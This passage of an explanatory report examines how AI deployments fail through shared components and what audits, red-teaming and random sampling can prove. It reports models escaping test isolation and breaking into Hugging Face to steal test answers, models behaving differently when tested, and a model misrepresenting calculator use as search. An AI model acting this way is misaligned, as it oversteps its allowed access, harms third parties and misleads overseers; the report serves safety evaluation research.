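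Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. During the outage, the system that manages EC2's physical servers lost its leases on many of them, and it could not use a server without a lease. It then tried to renew so many at once that the renewals expired before it could finish. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They recovered by limiting new work and restarting the machines that handled the leases.

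A backlog of network settings then made health checks fail on working equipment, and an automatic system took some of that equipment out of service. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removal. With a map of dependencies, they could have predicted many of the first failures, but not the overloads that prolonged the outage.

The map could also have overstated the harm. If the hospital's chatbot had run in this region, it might have kept answering patients on servers that were already on, as long as it didn't use DynamoDB or one of the affected load balancers.

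A random check of components would probably have missed the fault, even if it had included the updating program. Each copy worked by itself, and switching one off would have shown the other two taking over as intended. The failure happened only when a slow copy and a fast copy interfered with each other at the wrong moment. But a tester who didn't know about this flaw could still have learned a great deal about its consequences by making DynamoDB unreachable in a realistic replica of the region. AWS has since said it is building extra tests of how EC2's lease system recovers.

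### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a gateway library, like the one in the hospital's chatbot. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of it on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirm the compromise. The altered versions collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them and sent this data to the attackers.

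LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing releases. An application that uses LiteLLM doesn't need Trivy to run, so a map of the application's dependencies would have left Trivy out.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the altered versions. The number of victims is unknown because an automated system may download the same package many times. According to PyPI, 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version available, so the altered code spread quickly. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because that image specifies a fixed version of each package.

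InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes it to luck, because a bug in the malicious code started endless copies of a process and crashed the machine. Without that bug, the theft might have continued unnoticed.

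PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 79 minutes after the upload, and blocked the altered versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM says it took about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the registry and its timeline is more detailed. Blocking the package stopped new installations but could not recover stolen keys, so LiteLLM told anyone affected to replace every password and key on the machine.

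An audit of LiteLLM a day earlier would have found no malicious code, because the altered versions did not exist yet. Even on the day, reading the source code in LiteLLM's public repository would not have helped, because the malicious code was never there. But a random check of LiteLLM's users could easily have found the weakness that let the harm spread. If nearly half of all installations accept any new version, an auditor who examines a handful will probably find one that does.

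The case also gives a rough comparison between central and ordinary targets. According to PyPI, most malware on the registry arrives in newly created packages, which little other software can depend on yet. By contrast, people install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, with the models' usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked the company's internal systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

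The intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models, datasets or applications on its site.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that the company contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face then closed the two routes that had let the intruder run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials.

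Many models on the site descend from a few parents, so tampering with those parents could have caused a very large downstream loss. The harm stayed small partly because Hugging Face caught the intruder, and perhaps also because the models that broke in were looking for test answers, which did not require altering anything else. A break-in at a central component can therefore cause little downstream loss, but the small loss in this case is weak evidence that the next one will also be small.

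A random check might have found one of the flaws at Hugging Face or a gap in OpenAI's isolation controls. It would have been much less likely to reveal that a model could use them one after another, because the two companies would normally audit their systems separately. A map of who relies on whom would not have shown the path either, because it followed access rather than dependency. To find it in advance, OpenAI would have had to put a capable model with its safeguards off inside the test environment and see whether it could get out. The evaluation did this, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

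### From small teams and single incidents to whole deployments

The experiments with agent teams compare a central fault with a peripheral one under the same conditions, which no real incident does. But the coordinator in a four-agent team is one of only four components, while the most important component in a large deployment may be one of thousands. A large deployment may also have monitoring, spare suppliers and staff who can intervene. The ratios of 6 and 10 therefore show that the position of a fault can matter a great deal, but they can't be used as estimates for a hospital or a cloud provider.

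Incidents, by contrast, happen at full scale, but they become widely known because they were serious or strange. A central component that fails for two minutes without much harm seldom gets a public report, and neither does an obscure package that breaks one application. Three well-known cases therefore can't show how often central parts fail, or how much worse those failures are on average than other failures. They can still disprove a general claim. The us-east-1 failure shows that a system built from redundant parts can have a single point whose loss stops many services.

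None of the incidents shows that an AI deployment is metastable, because nobody varied the size of the damage to look for a critical size. The accounts also don't include a full count of downstream losses. AWS lists affected services and PyPI counts downloads, but neither reports how many applications stopped working or lost control of their keys.

People also intervened to end each of these incidents, whereas in the percolation models a failed node stays failed. The models can therefore overestimate how long the harm lasts. But they leave out failures caused by the recovery itself, which accounted for much of the disruption at AWS.

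An operator could get better evidence by testing a copy of its own deployment. It could switch off randomly chosen components, then the components with the most dependents, and count what stops in each case. The copy would need realistic traffic, and the test would have to continue through the recovery, because a count from the first few minutes would have missed most of what went wrong in us-east-1.

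## Do AI audits in fact sample at random?

Few AI auditors pick components at random. To draw a random sample, an auditor needs a list of every component in a deployment and permission to examine any of them, and often has neither. Most auditors examine what a company gives them access to or hires them to examine. Unlike a random sample, a fixed scope gives some components no chance of being selected.

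### How auditors choose what to test

Much of what people call AI auditing consists of tests on a single model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of research with advisers from over 30 countries, describes two of the most common. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models. In red-teaming, a group of people search a system for weaknesses, as an attacker would.

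Even if a developer drew a benchmark's questions at random from a larger pool, it would be sampling inputs to only one component. If the company behind the hospital's chatbot put 10,000 random questions to its model, it would learn a lot about the model but nothing about the gateway library or the cloud region. A red team chooses its attacks deliberately, but somebody else often chooses the target, which for a red team working for an AI developer is usually the developer's own model.

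Customers often check their suppliers with a questionnaire about security, backups and data handling. The hospital could send one to the model company and another to the cloud provider, but if the gateway library is free software, there may be no seller to answer one. Each supplier also describes only itself, and may not know that the hospital's backup model runs in the same cloud region as the chatbot.

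An audit of the finished application covers more, because every question to the chatbot passes through all its parts. But the auditor normally sees those parts only while they are working, so the audit may find wrong or dangerous answers without showing what would happen if the filter failed.

Some auditors sample records at random from systems that they and the company have already chosen. To check whether the company controls access to such a system, for example, an auditor might pick 25 staff accounts at random from a list and ask who approved each one.

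### What a red team can and cannot show

A red team can prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it and, unlike a fixed benchmark, can adapt its attacks to the system. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds little has not shown that the risk is low, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. The results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Some researchers therefore doubt that red-teaming is reliable or reproducible.

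The harm a model can do to customers depends heavily on its tools. A red team might test the hospital's model before it is connected to the appointment system. A trick that produces only a rude reply in that test could make the real chatbot cancel a patient's appointment.

Benchmarks have a similar problem because test conditions differ from real use. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Companies and governments still rely partly on such tests when deciding whether to release a model.

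Testing safeguards separately can also make people overconfident. Many developers plan for "defence in depth", which means using several safeguards so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. This depends on the safeguards being independent. If the hospital's filter and the software that monitors its chatbot both run in one cloud region, an outage there stops both, even if each passed its own test.

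Bengio and colleagues list system safety analysis as a method for studying such connections. Engineers use it to work out how component failures, or interactions between components, could endanger the whole system. Researchers have already applied it to AI, so the narrow scope of many audits isn't due to a lack of alternatives.

### Effects that build up across suppliers

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, reviewed research on audits of language models and found two main kinds. In the first, the auditor examines a model or a single component, such as a safety filter, usually leaving everything else unchanged. In the second, the auditor examines a finished application, mostly as a black box, looking at its inputs and outputs but not the parts in between. They argue that both kinds can miss effects that build up across components from several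 suppliers.

They call this build-up a cascade, but unlike a cascade in network science, it doesn't require any component to fail.

Their main example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes to it about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service reads both and reports a mental health crisis. The language model then receives a crisis plan and writes a reply based on it. The employee's stress has become a formal case at work, although each component may have done roughly what its maker intended. Separate tests of the components might find nothing wrong. An audit of the whole application might reveal the unnecessary report, but not which component to change.

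Wider audits are hard because each supplier can usually see and control only its own part of the system. Even if a developer publishes its model, the software around the model can remain hidden. An AI agent may also choose its tools while it works, so the components involved can differ between requests. The auditor then has no fixed list from which to draw a random sample.

Neumann and Singh base their argument on a brief review and illustrative examples. They don't count how many audits have each kind of scope or measure how often these effects cause harm. Published research may also not reflect the tests that companies run privately. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that developers routinely test applications for security flaws before release. They want audits of interactions in addition to tests of models.

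The experiments on cheating described earlier provide some of the missing evidence, since testing agents separately missed most of the problem.

To determine components' downstream loss, an auditor has to find out what happens when they fail or when an intruder takes them over, because studying how they influence one another in normal use is not enough.

### How banks choose what to attack

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests. Hired testers try to break into a firm using the methods of criminals or governments that might target it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) specifies which firms must take part, how they set the scope and how they deal with the results.

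A firm starts with its critical or important functions, such as payments, and identifies the systems that support them, including those run by suppliers. It proposes which functions to test, and its supervisor has to approve the choice. Specialists then study who might attack the firm and how, and the testers act out these scenarios on the live systems. A small control team manages the test, and the firm's own defenders don't know it is under way.

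The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which began in 2014, works in much the same way. It uses intelligence about attackers to plan test attacks on the systems behind a firm's important business services. Testers in both schemes choose targets based on the harm an attacker could do there, rather than at random. They can also follow an intruder's path from one component to the next.

DORA allows for shared suppliers too. The control team can include a supplier's staff if the scope of the test makes this relevant, according to the copy of the regulation on Glama, a software directory. If an attack on a shared supplier could disrupt customers outside finance, the supplier can agree to a pooled test. The supplier hires the testers, and several of its financial customers take part, with one of them directing the test. This could reveal that one intruder could reach several banks through the same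 supplier, which separate tests of each bank might miss.

Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that DORA treats an AI system supporting a financial service like any other information technology. A threat-led test could therefore include the language model behind a bank's chatbot. Firms generally keep their results confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many tests have included such a model.

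Threat-led tests also miss some risks. Hugging Face could hardly have learned from intelligence about known attackers that another company's models would break in during an evaluation. Such intelligence also wouldn't help much with accidents such as the failure in Amazon's us-east-1 region. Testers work on live systems, so they normally stop once they have shown that they could do damage. The test can therefore reveal how far an intruder would get, but not everything that would stop working afterwards.

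### Britain's rules for critical suppliers

Other British rules deal with what happens after a failure. Regulators require financial firms to identify their important services, set the maximum tolerable disruption to each, and map what each depends on. Firms must show that they could stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

Shelby contrasts these resilience rules with rules on trustworthy AI, such as the EU's AI Act. The AI rules cover whether a model or system is safe, fair and well documented, while the resilience rules cover whether a service could continue without one of its suppliers. A bank could meet all the AI rules while depending on one outside model it cannot replace. Shelby adds that different departments usually handle the two sets of rules and rarely share records, so a bank may approve a model without checking what depends on it. Shelby gives no figures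 on how often this happens.

Even a bank that maps its own suppliers can't see how many competitors depend on them. By November 2024, about three quarters of British financial firms in an official survey were using AI, and large general-purpose models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few providers of models and computing infrastructure could threaten the whole financial system.

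A law passed in 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then directly supervise the services it provides to the financial sector, instead of relying on each bank to check them. In July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers.

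The debate is partly about whether AI needs its own rules. The Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write any, arguing that the technology changes within months and existing rules already apply. Shelby doesn't ask for a new law either, but argues that firms have to apply the resilience rules to AI much more actively. Designation is compatible with both views, since the critical third party rules can apply to any kind of supplier. In May 2026, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience that reinforced their existing expectations of firms, including oversight of suppliers.

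However, the Treasury would designate suppliers, not models. If many banks run their own copies of the same open model, a hidden fault could affect them all, yet there may be no supplier whose services a regulator could supervise. Free software such as a gateway library raises the same problem.

Resilience tests can also miss a component that keeps running but is no longer reliable. Shelby gives the example of a model that scores loan applications. As the bank takes on a new type of customer, the scores become less accurate, but they still arrive on time and every monitor shows a working service. A test that measures only outages would miss this, as it would miss a tampered gateway.

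### The outside auditors due by 31 December 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six American technology companies and President Trump signed an accord on AI safety. It is voluntary and has four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three.

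The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set dates for these steps on 3 December. The White House announced that each would hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

The deadline is for hiring the auditors, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor could start work before the company has settled the standards to audit against.

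According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord's auditors are to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The controls cover a company's own models, including their capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and should prevent the models from hacking into other systems, so other companies' systems are considered as possible targets. The published commitments don't mention the cloud regions, software libraries or data suppliers that the models depend on.

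Some auditors may look at suppliers anyway. If a company's monitoring software runs on a rented cloud, an auditor checking that the software works as intended could reasonably ask what happens when the cloud fails. That will depend on each company's contract with its auditor. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest clouds, are not among the six companies. Even if all six audits are thorough, they may not show which suppliers the companies share unless the auditors compare their findings.

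Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter requirements, but the concern about scope fits what the companies have announced so far. Desai gives as one example of progress a new service that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents. Repeating the tests can catch changes in an agent, but it doesn't extend the audit to the agent's suppliers.

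### Narrow scope and single-part tests

Narrow coverage looks like the most common fault in AI audits, but without a count of audits by scope, this is a judgement. The criticism that auditors rely too heavily on random samples of components doesn't fit current practice well, though it would apply if regulators began asking for such samples.

The hospital could even do better by choosing at random what to audit, because it might pick the cloud region. An auditor hired to examine only the model will never examine the cloud region, no matter how many times the hospital repeats the audit.

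The current practice of starting with a model is often sensible, because so many finished agents rely on the same few model families. But a gateway or a cloud region can be just as important, and an auditor who examines only the model can't compare the downstream losses that would follow if each failed.

Testing parts one at a time is a separate problem, and auditing more parts doesn't fix it. The hospital could pay for a thorough audit of all five parts and the backup model, and each could pass even though the two models share one set of credentials.

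## What can a random sample of components establish?

Suppose an auditor could draw a random sample from a complete list of a deployment's components. What the auditor could learn depends on which of three quantities matters:

- the flaw rate, which is the share of components that have a flaw
- the average loss, which is the mean downstream loss when one component fails at random
- the largest loss, which is the greatest downstream loss an attacker could cause by choosing what to compromise

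A deployment may have hundreds of flaws in components that nothing depends on, or a single flaw in a gateway that everything depends on, so an auditor can't infer how many components the flaws could affect from the number of flaws, or vice versa.

A random sample gives unbiased estimates of the flaw rate and the average loss. Every component has the same chance of selection, so the results of many repeated audits would average out to the true values. This holds however the flaws and dependencies are arranged, provided that the test detects any flaw in a sampled component.

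The largest loss in a random sample of components can match the largest loss among all components but never exceed it, because every sampled component belongs to the full set. If the sample leaves out the most important component, the estimate is usually too low. Averaging over many audits doesn't remove this error, because it is always in the same direction.

### One hub among 10,000 components

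Take a deployment with 10,000 components. One of them, the hub, has 2,000 dependents, and the other 9,999 have none. Counting the failed component itself, the hub's failure costs 2,001 components and any other failure costs one. The average loss is

(9,999 × 1 + 2,001) / 10,000 = 1.2.

An auditor picks 500 components at random, switches each one off in a test copy of the deployment and counts how many components stop. The chance that the 500 include the hub is 5%, so in 95% of such audits the auditor misses it and finds an average and largest loss of 1. In the other 5%, the auditor finds an average loss of 5 and a largest loss of 2,001. Over many audits, the mean of these averages is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, which is the true average loss, but any single audit gives an average of either 1 or 5.

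An auditor who misses the hub also gets no warning. The usual margin of error depends on how much the results vary within the sample, and here all 500 losses are identical, so the calculated margin is zero. The chance of including the hub rises only in proportion to the sample size, so the auditor would have to test 5,000 components for a 50% chance and 9,500 for a 95% chance.

Real deployments probably offer more clues. A random sample of 500 software packages from Hu and colleagues' map would have about a 97% chance of including at least one with five or more direct dependents. The auditor would know from this that some packages matter more than others. But the sample would have only a 4% chance of including the heavily used openai library.

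### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the auditor inspects the 500 components for flaws and finds none. If D of the 10,000 components are flawed, the chance that the sample misses all of them is roughly 0.95^D, which is 5.1% for 58 flawed components and 4.8% for 59. At the usual 95% confidence level, statisticians reject any number that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with up to 58 flawed components.

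The bound limits the number of flaws but not their location, so the hub may have one. This would be unlikely if flaws arose by chance, but an attacker who wants to tamper with a single component has good reason to choose the hub. If the hub is the only flawed component, 95% of these audits will find no flaws.

When the trials are independent, as when a tester sends many separate prompts to a model, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is

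1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a medical paper from 1983. Zero failures in 520 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about one in 174. The limit is much looser for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI, reports an evaluator that raised no false alarms on 20 components, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 13.9%. The evaluator passed because the protocol's tolerance was 20%, but the paper warns that this result may not hold for kinds of component that weren't tested.

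### Testing every component can still find nothing

A large enough sample will include a hub. But an auditor who tests components one at a time will miss a loss that occurs only when several fail together, however large the sample.

Suppose the deployment has no hub and any one component can fail without affecting the others, but everything stops if 300 neighbouring components fail together, as in one of Berezin and colleagues' simulated lattices. An auditor who tests all 10,000 components individually will record a loss of one component each time. The auditor's figure for the average loss from a single fault will be correct, but an attacker who can disable 300 neighbours can cause the loss of all 10,000.

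The auditor left nothing out, so random choice isn't to blame here. If the deployment were equally vulnerable everywhere, an auditor who picked one component at random and switched it off together with its 299 nearest neighbours would see the collapse at the first attempt. Switching off 300 components scattered at random would probably not reveal it. A figure for the largest loss therefore means little without a limit on how many components the attacker can reach at once.

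Whether it is enough to test components one at a time depends on the kind of dependency. If every dependency is strict and nothing has a spare, a component stops only when something it needs, directly or indirectly, has failed. The loss from several failures together then can't exceed the sum of the losses each would cause alone, so an auditor who has tested every component can calculate an upper limit on the loss from any combination.

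That ceiling no longer holds when components have spares or need a minimum number of working neighbours. In the example, 300 components each cause a loss of 1 when they fail alone, which adds up to 300, but their joint failure causes a loss of 10,000. Backups make a deployment more reliable, but they make testing one component at a time a worse guide to the damage an attacker could do.

Random sampling becomes a problem when only a few combinations of components are dangerous. A system of 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs. If the only dangerous pair is a model and its backup, an auditor who tests pairs at random is very unlikely to find it.

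### Breadth does not replace depth

Tests of language models have a similar limit. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that when an evaluation gives a model a fixed number of tries at each problem, the results generally don't determine how the model would do with more tries per problem, however many problems the tester adds.

For example, suppose a model replies once to each of many risky requests, and 1% of the replies are harmful. This could mean that 1% of the requests always produce a harmful reply, or that every request produces one 1% of the time. If users then send each request 100 times, 1% of the requests will produce at least one harmful reply in the first case, and about 63% will in the second. Testing each request only once can't distinguish between the two cases, no matter how many requests are tested.

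In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without any tricks to get round the safeguards. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

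Small changes in wording mattered too. Angell and colleagues estimated that one request had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply from the model Phi-4. A reworded version had a 19% chance. A tester who sampled only the original wording would have had no reason to suspect the other.

### What a clean red-team result proves

Kaur applies the zero-failure bound to safety tests in which each trial is one prompt. The table gives the chance that a model with a given harm rate will pass a test with no harmful replies. The widely used benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

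| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts that bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

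Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common harms but almost useless for very rare ones. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to detect a harm rate of 1 in 100 by the 5% standard, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. For rare catastrophic harms, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

A clean result also does less to distinguish between two low harm rates than between two higher ones. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run shifts them by a factor of only 1.3.

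On this basis, Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one harmful reply. With 520 prompts, this is true when the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13%. But the comparison can mislead when that rate is above about 0.27%. The higher rate would then produce more than one harmful reply on average, so even a single one is evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than a clean result.

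These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. An auditor who draws components at random from a complete list doesn't need either assumption, because the random draw justifies the bound. Benchmark developers usually write or select their prompts, often in families with similar wording. If each family has 25 prompts and results within a family have a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

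Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real messages from users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show that the benchmark prompts differ from real attacks. But without a reason to think test prompts and real prompts are alike, a test that finds no harm places no upper limit on the harm rate after release.

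It can even be unclear what counts as one trial. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response in four of 328 test cases. The company had sampled five replies to each prompt but counted prompts instead of replies, so these figures don't show how often a single reply was harmful, which is what matters to a user. According to Kaur, a human red-team expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial, so counting a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

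The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, because developers have published few measurements. The figures in the table follow from arithmetic alone, but the row that applies to a particular model and harm is often unknown.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that produce a harmful result. Kaur argues that an evaluator can't tell from this rate alone how reassuring a failed attack is, and also has to know how often the attack would succeed against an acceptable model. Kaur calls the difference between the two rates discrimination.

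Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9, because the campaign is nine times as likely to fail on an acceptable model as on an unsafe one. If "unsafe" meant a harm rate of 0.1% and "acceptable" meant 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful response, to lower the odds as much.

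If the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break a model shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If it breaks 90% of both acceptable and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in all three cases.

Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations. To measure them, a developer would need to run the same attack on a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their attacks succeed against them. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate. And if the model under test behaves well because it recognises the test, a trial on the reference model will overstate how well the attack distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones.

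The same reasoning applies to software components. A clean scan of a gateway is reassuring only if the scanner would probably have flagged a tampered gateway. An auditor could check this by running the scanner on a copy of the gateway with a planted flaw.

### Random samples of real conversations

The closest thing to a random audit sample in current AI testing is a sample of conversations. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's reply and has an unreleased model write a new one (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues choose user messages uniformly at random from the eligible conversations, then estimate how common various kinds of misbehaviour will be after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

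This is an estimate of a flaw rate, which a random sample should estimate well. Across several releases, the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues predicted that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real one, so a larger sample would not have fixed it.

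The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better on the changes that mattered most, giving the closer estimate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and says that rare, severe failures still require targeted tests. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. The simulation also tests one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues found little benefit from simulating longer exchanges, but their graders judged only the final reply, so they could have missed harm that builds up over several replies.

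*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between random sampling and automated red-teaming. Random sampling preserves information about how common a behaviour is but finds too few extreme cases to study, while red-teaming finds extreme cases without giving their probability.

They try to get both by raising the threshold for bad behaviour in steps. Their program finds prompts that produce fairly bad behaviour, searches near those for worse, and multiplies the probabilities of passing each threshold. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold and one in ten of those passes the second, the combined probability is one in a hundred. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models would produce extremely long replies.

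Those probabilities apply to prompts that the program generates, so they don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs intermediate cases that lead towards the extreme. The 10,000-component example has none, because every component except the hub has a loss of 1.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

If the largest value in a sample is usually too low, perhaps a tester can estimate by how much. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. As well as recording whether each test request produced a harmful reply, they estimate the request's elicitation probability p, the chance that it will produce the behaviour in question. A request can have a measurable p even if it has never produced harm in a test.

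The forecast works as follows:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set. For each one, estimate S(ψ), the share of all requests that would score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest of n future requests.

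The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that produces a straight line here.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

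But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger than tenfold. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, although a model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, they predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

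The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will often represent later ones, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may put models to new uses. Even if the assumption holds, the method forecasts the worst of n random requests, and an attacker who searches deliberately may find something worse.

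### Later tests of the forecasts

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 in all. They used a random 30% of these to predict, accurately, how likely the other 70% were to include a request above a given level of risk.

This was a fairly easy test, however. The larger set was just over twice the size of the smaller one, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for up to 900 times as many requests as they had tested. Each request also had 25 versions, and the chance that the smaller set contained none of them was about 1 in 7,500, so nearly every kind of request in the larger set had a similar request in the smaller one.

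*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when a test set lacks a rare kind of request. In one experiment, a model had instructions to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Jones and colleagues' method typically misjudged the highest chance of a leak by a factor of more than 50.

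Schwarzer and Niekum had designed that experiment to make the forecast too low, but they found the same error with real prompts. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, by factors of 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

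Those factors are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast was least accurate, and the test sets had only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used. For some other measures, such as reply length, the forecasts tended to be too high. The method can therefore forecast too high or too low, and a tester can't always tell which from the sample alone.

A better formula would not make up for a missing kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can work. They propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to predict, which may help with a model but not with a map of dependencies. In the 10,000-component example, an auditor who misses the hub has 500 losses of 1 and cannot predict the hub's loss of 2,001 by fitting a curve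 to them.

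## When are chosen probes better, and how should an audit divide its effort?

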